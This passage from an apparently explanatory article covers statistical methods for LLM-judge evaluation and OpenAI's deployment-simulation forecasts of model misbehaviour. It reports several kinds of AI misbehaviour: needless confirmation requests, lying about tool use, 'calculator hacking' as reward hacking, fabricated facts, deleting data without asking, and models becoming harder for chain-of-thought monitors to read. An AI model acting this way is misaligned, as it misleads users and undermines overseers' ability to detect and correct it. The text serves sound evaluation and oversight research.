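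In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) make this criticism of research on search engines, where judges often have high correlations on dozens of very different systems. In their own experiments, judges had trouble detecting small but statistically significant differences, and they favoured search systems that used language models. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise found that automatic rankings of chatbots became much worse when the chatbots were similar in quality.

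Telling similar systems apart also takes more verdicts than common benchmarks provide. To save money, many benchmarks compare every model with one fixed reference model, the *anchor*. A comparison between two systems is then decisive only if they get different results against the anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) calculate that it takes 617 decisive comparisons to detect that one system is better when it wins 55% of them. Since 39% to 55% of prompts are not decisive, the test needs 1,012 to 1,372 prompts, but the benchmark they studied, Arena-Hard-v2.0, has 750.

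A very strong anchor wastes the most prompts because it beats nearly every other model. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, tau with the human ranking was 0.32 when OpenAI's o3 was the anchor and 0.58 when Qwen3 32B was. Averaged over all anchors, tau was 0.90 with the ranking from the same judge's comparisons of every pair, but only 0.48 with the human ranking. Having the judge compare every pair would therefore mostly have removed the smaller discrepancy, the one between the judge's anchor-based and full rankings.

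A judge with the same error rates for every system can still rank the systems wrongly if it uses more than two grades. Suppose the grades are 1, 2 and 3, and the judge is always right about true 1s and 3s but marks half of the true 2s as 1. All of System X's answers are true 2s. 60% of System Y's answers are true 1s and 40% are true 3s, so its true average is 1.8, below X's 2. The judge gives X an average of 1.5 and Y an average of 1.8, which reverses their order.

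Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove a more general version of this result. With two grades, a judge that does better than guessing ranks systems correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them, as the first section's formula implies. With three or more grades, there are systems whose order no method can recover from the judge's scores alone, even with unlimited data. How much this matters depends on the systems. When they allowed error rates to vary between systems, their estimated rankings barely changed on a conversation benchmark with clear tiers of quality, but changed more on Omni-MATH, where the systems were close together.

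### Correcting the rate with hand-graded replies

A sample of hand-graded replies gives estimates of t and f, the shares of failures and of good replies that the judge flags. Solving the first section's formula, reported rate = π·t + (1 − π)·f, for the true rate π gives

π = (reported rate − f) / (t − f).

Epidemiologists call this the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on disease screening. They call t the *sensitivity* of a test and 1 − f its *specificity*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator for language-model judges, and Lee and colleagues recommend the correction with a confidence interval.

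Judge B has a t of two thirds and an f of a seventh, so its reading is 19.5% when the true rate is 10%. Correcting that reading gives (0.195 − 0.143) / (0.667 − 0.143), or about 10%.

That calculation assumes that the evaluator knows t and f exactly. If people graded 100 good replies to estimate f, the standard error would be 0.035. With an f of 0.108 instead of 0.143, the corrected rate would be 16%, and with an f of 0.178 it would be 4%. Dividing by t − f enlarges every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a result from the medical literature that the variance of the estimate grows with 1/(t − f)².

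*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction when GPT-5.4 judged 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers as similar or dissimilar. In a test set of 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Because it wrongly called 3.2% of the dissimilar pairs similar, the corrected rate is negative whenever the reported rate is below 3.2%. The researchers replaced these negative values with zero.

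The correction cannot help if the judge misses every defect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked conversations with automated transaction agents in a live product and caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. In one batch it flagged nothing, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the reported rate is zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

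### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* is another way to combine a few human labels with many verdicts. The evaluator has people grade a random sample of the replies and runs the judge on all of them. The version called PPI++, which Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, write out alongside their own method, estimates the true rate as

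H − ω·(J_sample − J_all),

where H is the human failure rate in the sample, J_sample the judge's rate in the same sample, J_all the judge's rate on all replies, and ω a weight.

Suppose people grade 500 of the 10,000 replies and find 10.4% failures, while Judge B flags 20.0% of these 500 and 19.5% of all 10,000. Because the judge flags a slightly larger share of the sample than of the full set, the sample probably contains a slightly larger share of failures too. With ω = 1, the estimated failure rate across all 10,000 is 10.4 − (20.0 − 19.5) = 9.9%.

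The judge's bias cancels out because it affects both J_sample and J_all. For any fixed ω, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the sample is random. ω affects only precision, and its best value for a useless judge is zero, which reduces the estimate to the human rate.

The number of human labels the judge saves depends on R², the squared correlation between its verdicts and those labels. With unlimited verdicts and the best weight, n labels give an estimate as precise as n / (1 − R²) labels would give without a judge. For Judge B at a failure rate of 10%, R² is about 0.16, so 500 labels give the same precision as about 590 without the judge.

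Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no correction method can save more than half of the human labels. For example, suppose a system fails on 1,000 of 10,000 questions and the judge also makes 1,000 mistakes. The most useful such judge catches every failure and raises 1,000 false alarms, so half of its flags are wrong. Its R² is 0.44, and 500 labels combined with its verdicts give as precise an estimate as 900 labels alone. As failures become rarer, the best possible R² rises towards one half, and so does the share of labels saved.

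The condition often holds for a new frontier model, since the available judges are usually older or weaker. Dorner and colleagues also found that the savings in practice were smaller than the limit allows. A judge more accurate than the system can save more labels. Judge A, at a failure rate of 30%, has an R² of 0.73, which makes each label worth almost four labels used without the judge. Zhang and colleagues combined several easily obtained signals, including judge scores and the model's own confidence, to estimate accuracy separately for each subject or difficulty level. They report efficiency gains of 2.7 to 11 times on eight benchmarks.

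### When the population changes

The two corrections fail under different kinds of change. Suppose the evaluator calibrated Judge B when 30% of replies were failures, and the true rate then fell to 10% while t and f stayed the same. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works, because t and f are the only calibration results it uses. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels would still give an estimate of about 19.5%, because Judge B's misses and false alarms cancelled at 30%, so the correction from the old sample is zero on average. To work at the new rate, prediction-powered inference needs a freshly labeled random sample from the new population.

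If t or f changes, a Rogan–Gladen correction that uses the old values fails too. A new model may write in a style that leads the judge to flag more good replies. Suppose this raises f from a seventh to a fifth for a model that truly fails 10% of the time. The judge flags 24.7% of its replies, and correcting this with the old error rates gives an estimated failure rate of 19.8%. An older model that fails 15% of the time, and whose rate is estimated correctly, would look better than the new one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* identifies this as a general danger of sharing one calibration between models, since the corrected difference between them can have the wrong sign.

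When only the mix of requests has changed, the evaluator may be able to reuse the old labels by weighting them. If coding requests are 10% of the benchmark and 40% of real traffic, each labelled coding request gets a weight of four. Zhang and colleagues build such weights into their estimator. The method assumes that the model and the judge behave the same way within each type of request. Large weights also make the estimate depend on a few labelled cases.

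All of these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) question this for properties such as toxicity, where a rater may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable but has to pick one. Human raters and LLM judges may settle such cases differently. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge selected by the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one selected by allowing for several reasonable answers. Prediction-powered inference does not remove this problem, because it moves the estimate towards the answers raters give when they have to pick one.

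## Can replayed conversations forecast how often a new model will misbehave?

The corrections for a judge's errors all use replies that a system gave to real users, and an unreleased model has given none. But its developer can have it answer the requests that people sent to the previous model.

Williams and colleagues call this *deployment simulation*. Williams and two of the co-authors described a forerunner, production evaluations, on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), researchers could use the earlier method to predict whether a kind of misbehaviour was about to become far more common. In the 2026 study, the team took on the harder task of predicting a rate for each kind of misbehaviour, then compared it with the rate among users after release.

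### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has six steps.

1. Sample prefixes. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each one they keep the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the *prefix*, and delete the rest.
2. Regenerate the next reply. The new model reads each prefix and answers it, in an environment that imitates the live product.
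3. Audit. An automated search goes through the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Freeze the graders. The team adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions that a judge model will use to detect each one.
5. Forecast. The share of simulated replies that the judge flags is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour.
6. Measure again. After release, the same judge with the same instructions grades the new model's real conversations.

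The team regenerates only one reply per conversation. The user's next message responded to the old model's reply, so a longer replay would also need a simulated user. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The study covers four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026, each in its "Thinking" version, which reasons before it answers. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations, some 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violence, and the other nine mostly concern deception, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking did all the grading. The team used GPT-5's conversations to make forecasts but did not forecast GPT-5's own behaviour. That leaves three releases with 20 forecasts each, or 60 forecasts to compare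 with outcomes.

The conversations come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, requests from developers' own software and anything with an attached file. Both the forecasts and the outcomes come from this filtered traffic, so even a perfect match between them would not establish how the model behaves in a company's private account.

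### Three tests and two scores

The first test is *taxonomy coverage*, which is met if an audit after release finds no important kind of misbehaviour missing from the list. Only one new kind appeared in ChatGPT traffic during the period, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Running the audit in hindsight showed that it would have found this behaviour before release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour.

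Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one fairly common behaviour is thin evidence. Their test also assumes that the audit detects every new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. If the audit misses a kind in simulated replies, it will probably miss it in real ones too, and the list will look complete when it isn't.

The second test, *directional accuracy*, checks whether the simulation correctly predicts that a known misbehaviour will become more or less common. The third and most demanding test, *rate calibration*, measures how close the forecast rate is to the real one.

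To measure calibration, the team mostly uses the *symmetric multiplicative error*, which for two rates r₁ and r₂ is the larger of r₁/r₂ and r₂/r₁. If the real rate is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 20 and 5 both have an error of 2×. This measure fits the team's concern with forecasts that are off by a large factor. To avoid dividing by zero, the team adds half a case to each count and one reply to each total.

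The trouble with a ratio is that it ignores how many cases lie behind it. Forecasting one case and seeing four gives an error of 4×, as does forecasting 100 and seeing 400, though the first could easily be chance. For statistical tests the team therefore used the *binomial negative log-likelihood* (NLL). If the judge flags K of N real replies and the forecast rate was p,

NLL = −[K·log p + (N − K)·log(1 − p)].

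Apart from a constant, this score is the negative logarithm of the forecast probability of what happened, so a lower score means a less surprising outcome. A forecaster gets the lowest score on average by stating the true rate, so there is no incentive to overstate or understate it.

NLL gives far more weight to common misbehaviour than to rare misbehaviour. The GPT-5.4 forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5 for extremism and 2.5 for fabricated facts. But fabricated facts were 70 times as common, so the error in their forecast added about 40 times as much to NLL, relative to a perfect forecast. Neither score reflects which of the two does more damage.

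### The direction of large changes

In the most widely quoted result, the simulation correctly predicted whether the real rate of a forbidden-content category would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by at least 1.5× between one model and the next. OpenAI's usual test, the difficult prompts from the first section, was right in 7 of those cases. Over all 20 categories, including those that the difficult prompts don't cover, the simulation was right for 84% of changes this large.

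One category, extremism, accounts for part of the gap between 12 and 7. The difficult prompts about extremism produced no failures in any of the models, so their results gave no direction, which counts as three of their six misses. The simulation scored three hits on extremism, but at rates near one per 100,000, which is two or three replies in a sample of 200,000. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 of 10.

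On smaller changes, the simulation did no better than the difficult prompts. It was right in 8 of the remaining 14 cases and the difficult prompts were right in 9, both close to chance.

A developer deciding on a release can see which rates changed in the simulation, but not which will change by 1.5× in deployment. Going by the rounded rates that Williams and colleagues publish, the simulation showed a change of at least 1.5× in 12 cases. The direction was right in 10 of them, and in 7 the real rate also changed by at least 1.5×. These counts better indicate how useful such a forecast is before release, and they are still a good result.

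### Against the assumption that nothing changes

The simplest baseline used by Williams and colleagues takes the old model's real rate in each category as the forecast for the new model. Meteorologists test forecasting methods against a similar baseline, called "persistence", which assumes that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast better than their baseline, but it did not.

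The table gives six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous rate (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Realised rate | Error of forecast | Error of previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
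| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |

The method's strongest result was its forecast for lying about tools. The rate of lying more than tripled, an increase that could not be predicted from the old rate, and the forecast was off by 4%.

For harassment, the simulation was less accurate than assuming no change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. It predicted that the rate would fall from 56 to 36.5, but the real rate rose to 63.4. The forecast was too low because the simulation undercounted harassment even for the older model. When the team simulated GPT-5.2, the rate came out at 37.6, about a third below the real rate of 56. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same factor would have given about 54, which is much closer to the real rate but no better than assuming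 no change.

The simulation had the lower NLL in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average NLL was slightly higher than the baseline's. To test the average, the team took the difference between the two scores in each category and compared the real result with every possible combination of signs, since the signs would be random if both methods were equally good. About two thirds of the combinations favour the simulation at least as much as the real result does (p = 0.66). The simulation's better score on lying about tools nearly offsets its worse score on fabricated facts. Most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking, which it forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 when the real rate was 35.2.

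Williams and colleagues attribute the result to the similarity of the two models and to a fixed bias in their pipeline, which hurts forecasts most where rates changed little. The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the other 9. This grouping partly determines the outcome, because the previous rate is by definition off by at least 1.5× in the first group and by less than that in the second.

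Across the 60 pairs, forecast and realised rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any method that reflects these differences will correlate well. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the baseline, which uses the previous rates as its forecast. The median error is about 1.5× for both. The simulation was wrong by more than a factor of two in five categories and the baseline in seven, but the simulation's largest error was 21× and the baseline's about 5×.

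For GPT-5.4, a developer could have estimated a typical rate from last month's figures. The simulation was useful for the few rates that were about to change, which last month's figures could not have predicted. It also gave false alarms, and a developer needs some idea of how many before acting on a warning.

### What the team fixed, and when

The history of the preregistration is complicated, and Williams and colleagues set it out in an appendix.

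The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, which they say was before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20. They first looked at the outcomes, from conversations between March 12 and 26, on April 21. The scored forecasts were therefore made after the release but before the researchers saw the outcomes. The figure of 198 for lying about tools comes from the second set, so OpenAI did not have it when it decided to release the model.

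After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes, both of which had made the simulation look better by comparison. A programming error had made the difficult-prompts baseline too weak. The team had also miscopied the previous rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Since the realised rate was 322.3, the wrong figure made the assumption of no change look far less accurate than it was. Williams and colleagues give the results at each stage.

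| Stage | Categories won against previous rates | p | Categories won against difficult prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of April 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts, corrected baselines | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Nine categories allow 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of them favour the simulation at least as much as the observed result does. This gives a p-value of 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The team says the result should not be called confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts of March 6, the only ones available at the time of the release, did not significantly beat either baseline.

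The difficult prompts were also a weak baseline for forecasting rates. To turn a benchmark score into a rate, the team fitted a straight line for each category, on logarithmic scales, to the results of only three earlier models, which is barely enough to determine a line. For non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the benchmark, this method gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation's forecast was 12, and the real rate was 11.4.

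Little of this reached the wider public. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as preregistered. It compares them with the baselines only for categories that changed by at least 1.5×, which leaves out the null result. In a forum summary, Williams and colleagues attribute the 12 of 13 result, given as "92%", to their GPT-5.4 study. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right. The other nine are retrospective. The Decoder, a news site, listed among its key points that the simulation "correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time", without mentioning the size of the change.

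Outside critics have said little about the forecasts so far. The short discussion under the forum summary is about whether models notice the simulation. The most damaging facts about the forecasts come from the study's own appendix.

### The same grader on both sides

Williams and colleagues had good reason to use the same judge for both the forecast and the outcome. If the judge had changed in between, nobody could tell whether a mismatch came from the simulation or from the grading. But with a single judge, the comparison tests only how well the simulation forecasts the judge's grades, not whether those grades are correct for either set of replies.

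A judge's false positives can hide a large forecast error. Suppose a simulation produces 10 harmful replies per 100,000 and the real model produces 40, so the forecast is wrong by a factor of four. The judge catches half of the harmful replies and also flags 50 harmless ones per 100,000. The formula from the first section then gives 5 + 50 = 55 flagged replies per 100,000 in the simulation and 20 + 50 = 70 in real use, so the forecast appears to be off by a factor of only about 1.3.

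A judge that correctly clears 99.95% of harmless replies still wrongly flags 50 per 100,000, which is higher than most of the rates in the study and can hide an error in the forecast. These false alarms would also make the old and new models look more alike than they are, which would make the assumption of no change look more accurate, as much as it would the simulation.

Missed cases have a different effect. If the judge misses half of all harmful replies in both the replayed conversations and deployment, and raises no false alarms, the ratio between forecast and outcome is correct, but both rates are half their true values. If the judge missed every harmful reply, both rates would be measured as zero and the forecast would appear to match the outcome perfectly.

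The comparison does expose a judge that treats simulated and real replies differently. It can't expose errors that are the same on both sides.

Williams and colleagues say that their graders had passed earlier validation but may still be imperfect. OpenAI later found that a poor score for GPT-5.5 on hateful content came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. It also suspected that the software that removes personal details from conversations was causing false alarms for fabricated facts, perhaps more for one model than for another. Such a difference could look like a change in behaviour.

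People can check for false alarms by reading a few hundred flagged replies. Misses are much harder to find. If the judge misses 20 cases per 100,000, a person has to read about 5,000 unflagged replies to find one.

OpenAI did test for misses in a different monitor, which watches coding agents inside the company. It recognised 97.6% of serious cases in a set of 21 real transcripts, each run ten times, and 69% of borderline cases in a set of 63. OpenAI then deleted the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a kind that nobody had thought of. Without the description, the monitor rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, though it gave 95% of all the serious cases at least the next grade down. These tests can only use cases that somebody has already found.

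### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has published forecasts for newer models, which allow further checks of the method. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, it replayed conversations with GPT-5.4 and estimated, for example, that 56 in 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. It called the pipeline "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi compared the deception results with those from a replay of GPT-5.4, rather than with GPT-5.4's real traffic, and thought they looked about even overall.

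The next report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), does not show how those forecasts turned out. OpenAI says the pipeline had changed too much since April for a fair comparison, and promises to prioritize such checks in future. The new harassment forecast, for GPT-5.6 Sol, was 8.6 per 100,000. That is less than a sixth of the GPT-5.5 forecast, although OpenAI expected the two models to produce about the same amount of forbidden content on average. Much of the drop may therefore come from changes in the measurement rather than in the models.

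OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay conversations from its own deployment and compared the simulated rates of misbehaviour with the real ones, instead of checking its forecasts. The median error was 1.2× for forbidden content and 1.5× for deception and similar behaviour. This is a useful test of the replay, but an easier one than forecasting, because the requests come from the same deployment that the simulation imitates.

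OpenAI also began forecasting the change between models by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that a bias affecting both can cancel out, as it would have in the harassment example. From this comparison, it expected Sol to produce 40% more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5 and to misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. It identified these changes at a 10% significance level without correcting for testing many categories, so up to one category in ten could have been flagged even if nothing had changed.

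Monitoring at OpenAI partly confirmed one such forecast. In a simulation of the company's internal coding work, Sol took seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of Sol. However, some of the replayed conversations came from staff using an early version of Sol, so the forecast was not based only on the old model's traffic.

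GPT-6 Astra followed in September. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

A halving is good news if the monitor detects misbehavior as well as it did before. OpenAI's graders for deception and its monitor for coding agents read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. A reply counts as "fabricated facts" only if this reasoning shows that the model did not believe its claim. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that the model is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that a monitor can less easily infer such things from its reasoning. Transformer, an AI news publication, quotes Tomek Korbak, a core contributor to the deployment simulation study, as "deeply worried" by this trend.

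Suppose two models deceive users equally often, but the newer one reveals the deception in its reasoning half as often. The grader will detect half as much deception from the newer model in the simulation, and the same drop in real traffic after release, so the forecast will count as accurate.

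## How closely must the replayed conversations and tools resemble real ones?

Even with a perfect grader, a replay can give the wrong rate because its environment differs from the live product (an environment error) or because its conversations come from an older model's users (a prefix error). Williams and colleagues measured both for GPT-5.4.

### Three rates and two errors

For each kind of misbehaviour, they compared three rates:

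- F, the forecast, is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's conversations in the replay environment.
- S, the self-replay, is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers its own users' conversations in the same environment.
- R is the real rate among GPT-5.4's users.

S and R involve the same model and the same kind of conversations, so apart from chance, any difference between them comes from the environment. F and S involve the same model and environment, so any difference between them comes from the conversations. The two ratios multiply to give the whole error:

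F / R = (F / S) · (S / R).

Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000. Something in the replay environment makes the model misbehave half as often, so S is 20. But the old conversations happen to provoke this misbehaviour twice as often as the new ones, so F is 40 and the forecast looks perfect. If the developer repairs the environment, the forecast rises to 80, twice the real rate.

In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. Williams and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, since one might expect changes in what users ask to matter more. OpenAI considers it good news because a developer can improve the environment more easily than it can predict what people will ask.

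The team suspects the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. The later self-replay of GPT-5.5 had a median error of 1.2× for forbidden content, which is consistent with an improvement. OpenAI adds that the larger errors in that check were in the rarer categories, where chance could explain most of them. But the worst errors can be large even when the median is small, and the 21× error was in a category outside forbidden content.

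A developer can split the error this way only after release, because S requires conversations with the new model's own users. Before release, the developer can measure the environment error for the old model and hope the environment affects the new one in the same way. The 2.5× figure comes from one pair of similar models in the same product, so it is not a general limit on how much changing conversations can matter.

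### Calculator hacking

The 21× error was for calculator hacking, in which a model does a sum with the browser tool and presents it as a search. A user who sees a search may think the answer came from a source rather than from arithmetic. OpenAI classes this as *reward hacking*, which means learning to score highly in training without doing what the developers wanted.

The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. A replay of GPT-5's conversations would have revealed it in time, even though GPT-5 had not behaved this way. A replay can therefore expose a new behaviour that is absent from the old conversations, as long as they contain requests that trigger it.

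GPT-5.2 still showed the behaviour 11.0 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall by about 85% to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate more than tripled to 35.2. The conversations can explain a factor of at most 2.5 in this roughly 21-fold error, so the environment must explain a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues don't identify what in the environment suppressed the behaviour. The behaviour depends on calling a tool, so a small difference in how the replay offered the browser might have been enough. But lying about tools also depends on tools, and the forecast for that was off by only 4%.

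An environment error this large can also make new misbehaviour harder to find. In 200,000 replies, calculator hacking would appear about 70 times at the real rate but only three or four times at the simulated rate. The team assumes that its audit finds every new behaviour that appears at least ten times. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the replay might have produced too few cases for anyone to notice.

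Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far one can rely on the pipeline. OpenAI explains that if large errors happen even occasionally, a developer who sees a forecast jump can't tell whether the model has changed or the simulation has gone wrong.

### Simulating the tools

A chatbot with a browser is fairly easy to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and contact servers, and the results depend on the state of those files, programs and servers at the time. Recreating that state exactly is often impossible. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems instead could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast.

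Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to generate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on tasks from the company's own staff. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each run, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools with four aids:

1. The original run. If GPT-5.5 makes the same call as GPT-5.4 did, the simulator can return the recorded result, and for a similar call it can adapt it. It can also reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.
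2. The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can run commands there and return the actual output, unless they need a network or some other outside system.
3. A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, which gives examples of what each tool normally returns.
4. Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

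To measure realism, the team gave a *discriminator*, also based on GPT-5.4, the beginning of a run and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated. The discriminator had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped by itself, and combining them helped more.

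### What the discriminator test can detect

A score near 50% suggests that the simulated tools have no obvious flaws, but it is very weak evidence about whether rare misbehaviour occurs at the right rate.

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share p of real runs and a smaller share q of simulated ones, and the runs are otherwise indistinguishable. The best strategy is to call a run real if it shows the behaviour and the other doesn't, and to guess in all other cases. This is right with probability

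1/2 + (p − q)/2.

The rate of calculator hacking was 35.2 per 100,000 in real conversations and 1.7 per 100,000 in simulated ones. A judge who used only this difference to tell real conversations from simulated ones would be right 50.02% of the time, and distinguishing that from guessing would take roughly 36 million comparisons. A simulation could therefore underestimate a behaviour by a factor of 21 and still pass a realism test of this kind.

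The discriminator picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time. If it were the best possible discriminator, that would mean it was right 50.5% of the time, and by the same formula p and q could differ by up to one percentage point, or 1,000 cases per 100,000. That is about three times the rate of GPT-5.4's most common misbehaviour in ChatGPT, fabricating facts, which occurred 322 times per 100,000.

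The discriminator was probably not the best possible one either. The real endings came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so they would have differed somewhat even with perfect tools, and a good enough discriminator could have used those differences. The team also spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator's instructions and the discriminator's, so the final score partly reflects which side improved more.

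A simulator can also fail the test without distorting any rate. If it always got the date format slightly wrong, a discriminator could spot every simulated run, though the error might not affect what the agent did.

OpenAI's direct comparison of rates is more relevant evidence. When GPT-5.4 redid its own coding tasks with simulated tools, OpenAI found that its rates of misbehaviour were "just about, within error bars" of the rates in real use. This is the same comparison of S with R, but for coding agents. But error bars on rare behaviours are wide, so a rate can fall within them and still be off by a large factor.

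Simulation is also easier when a model repeats its own work, because the model will probably make many of the same calls and the simulator can copy the recorded results. Williams and colleagues note that the original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. A model with a new way of misbehaving is likely to take such a path.

### Public conversations from 2023 and 2024

Researchers outside the company have no access to recent private conversations. To find out how much this matters, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators had offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for consent to publish the chats. The team randomly sampled 100,000 chats and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each.

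Replaying WildChat conversations gave an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for conversations from the previous model's deployment. The difference is statistically significant but small, given that the WildChat conversations were about two years old and came from volunteers using much weaker models. Many kinds of misbehaviour seem to depend more on the model than on the details of the conversation. Predictions from the WildChat replays about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

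*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) studied the same data in more detail and added two earlier models, GPT-5 and o3. With WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate as with real users. Since these chats from 2023 can trigger the behaviour, the conversations are unlikely to explain its near absence from the GPT-5.4 simulation. This fits the finding that the environment was the cause.

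Individual forecasts can be much less accurate than the average. The range that covers 95% of the WildChat forecasts includes errors of up to a factor of 11 in either direction. An outside auditor could use such a forecast to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but not to decide whether a rate had doubled.

Auditors also usually can't see a model's chain of thought, which the graders read when grading the misalignment categories. Both publications measured the effect of leaving it out, and their results differed.

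| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, GPT-5 and o3 |
| Mean error with chain of thought | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| Mean error without it | 3.1× | 4.0× |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences to their additional models. Their list of categories also differs slightly. In both cases, the loss from hiding the reasoning is modest on average, and Williams and colleagues did not find it statistically significant. The loss was much larger for concealing uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. This is unsurprising, since a confident-sounding reply doesn't show doubts that appear only in the reasoning.

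WildChat was least useful for misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including lying about tools, fabricating facts and claiming to have finished work. They report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the other categories.

That figure is difficult to reconcile with their other results. The error measure can't go below 1×, so an error 37 times larger would mean an average of at least 37× for these six categories. Yet the average for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, was only 3.6×. The two numbers must have been averaged differently. A few extreme misses, such as a category with almost no cases in WildChat, can dominate an ordinary mean while barely changing a geometric mean. A separate measure that allows for small counts also found significantly worse forecasts for the six categories,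 so the finding that they were worse is more trustworthy than the 37-fold figure.

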